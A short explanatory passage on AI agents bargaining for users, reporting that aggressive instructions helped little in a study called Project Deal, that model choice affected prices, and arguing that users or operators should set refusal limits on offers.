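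Giving an agent tougher instructions may not help its user much. In *Project Deal*, aggressive instructions did not significantly improve people's chances of selling or lower the prices they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, though some of that difference may reflect which items they sold.

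An agent also needs to be able to refuse offers. Suppose it bargains over $100 with someone who makes a single offer. He should offer $1 if he knows the agent accepts any positive amount, but $40 if he knows it refuses anything less. With such a limit, the user loses a deal when the other person cannot offer that much, so the user or the operator must set the limit for the particular purchase.

In a game with several rounds, an agent can cooperate first and stop if the other side cheats, as GPT-5.2 mostly did. People seem willing to accept this, since they cooperated more with fair agents than with agents that aimed above all to help their partner.
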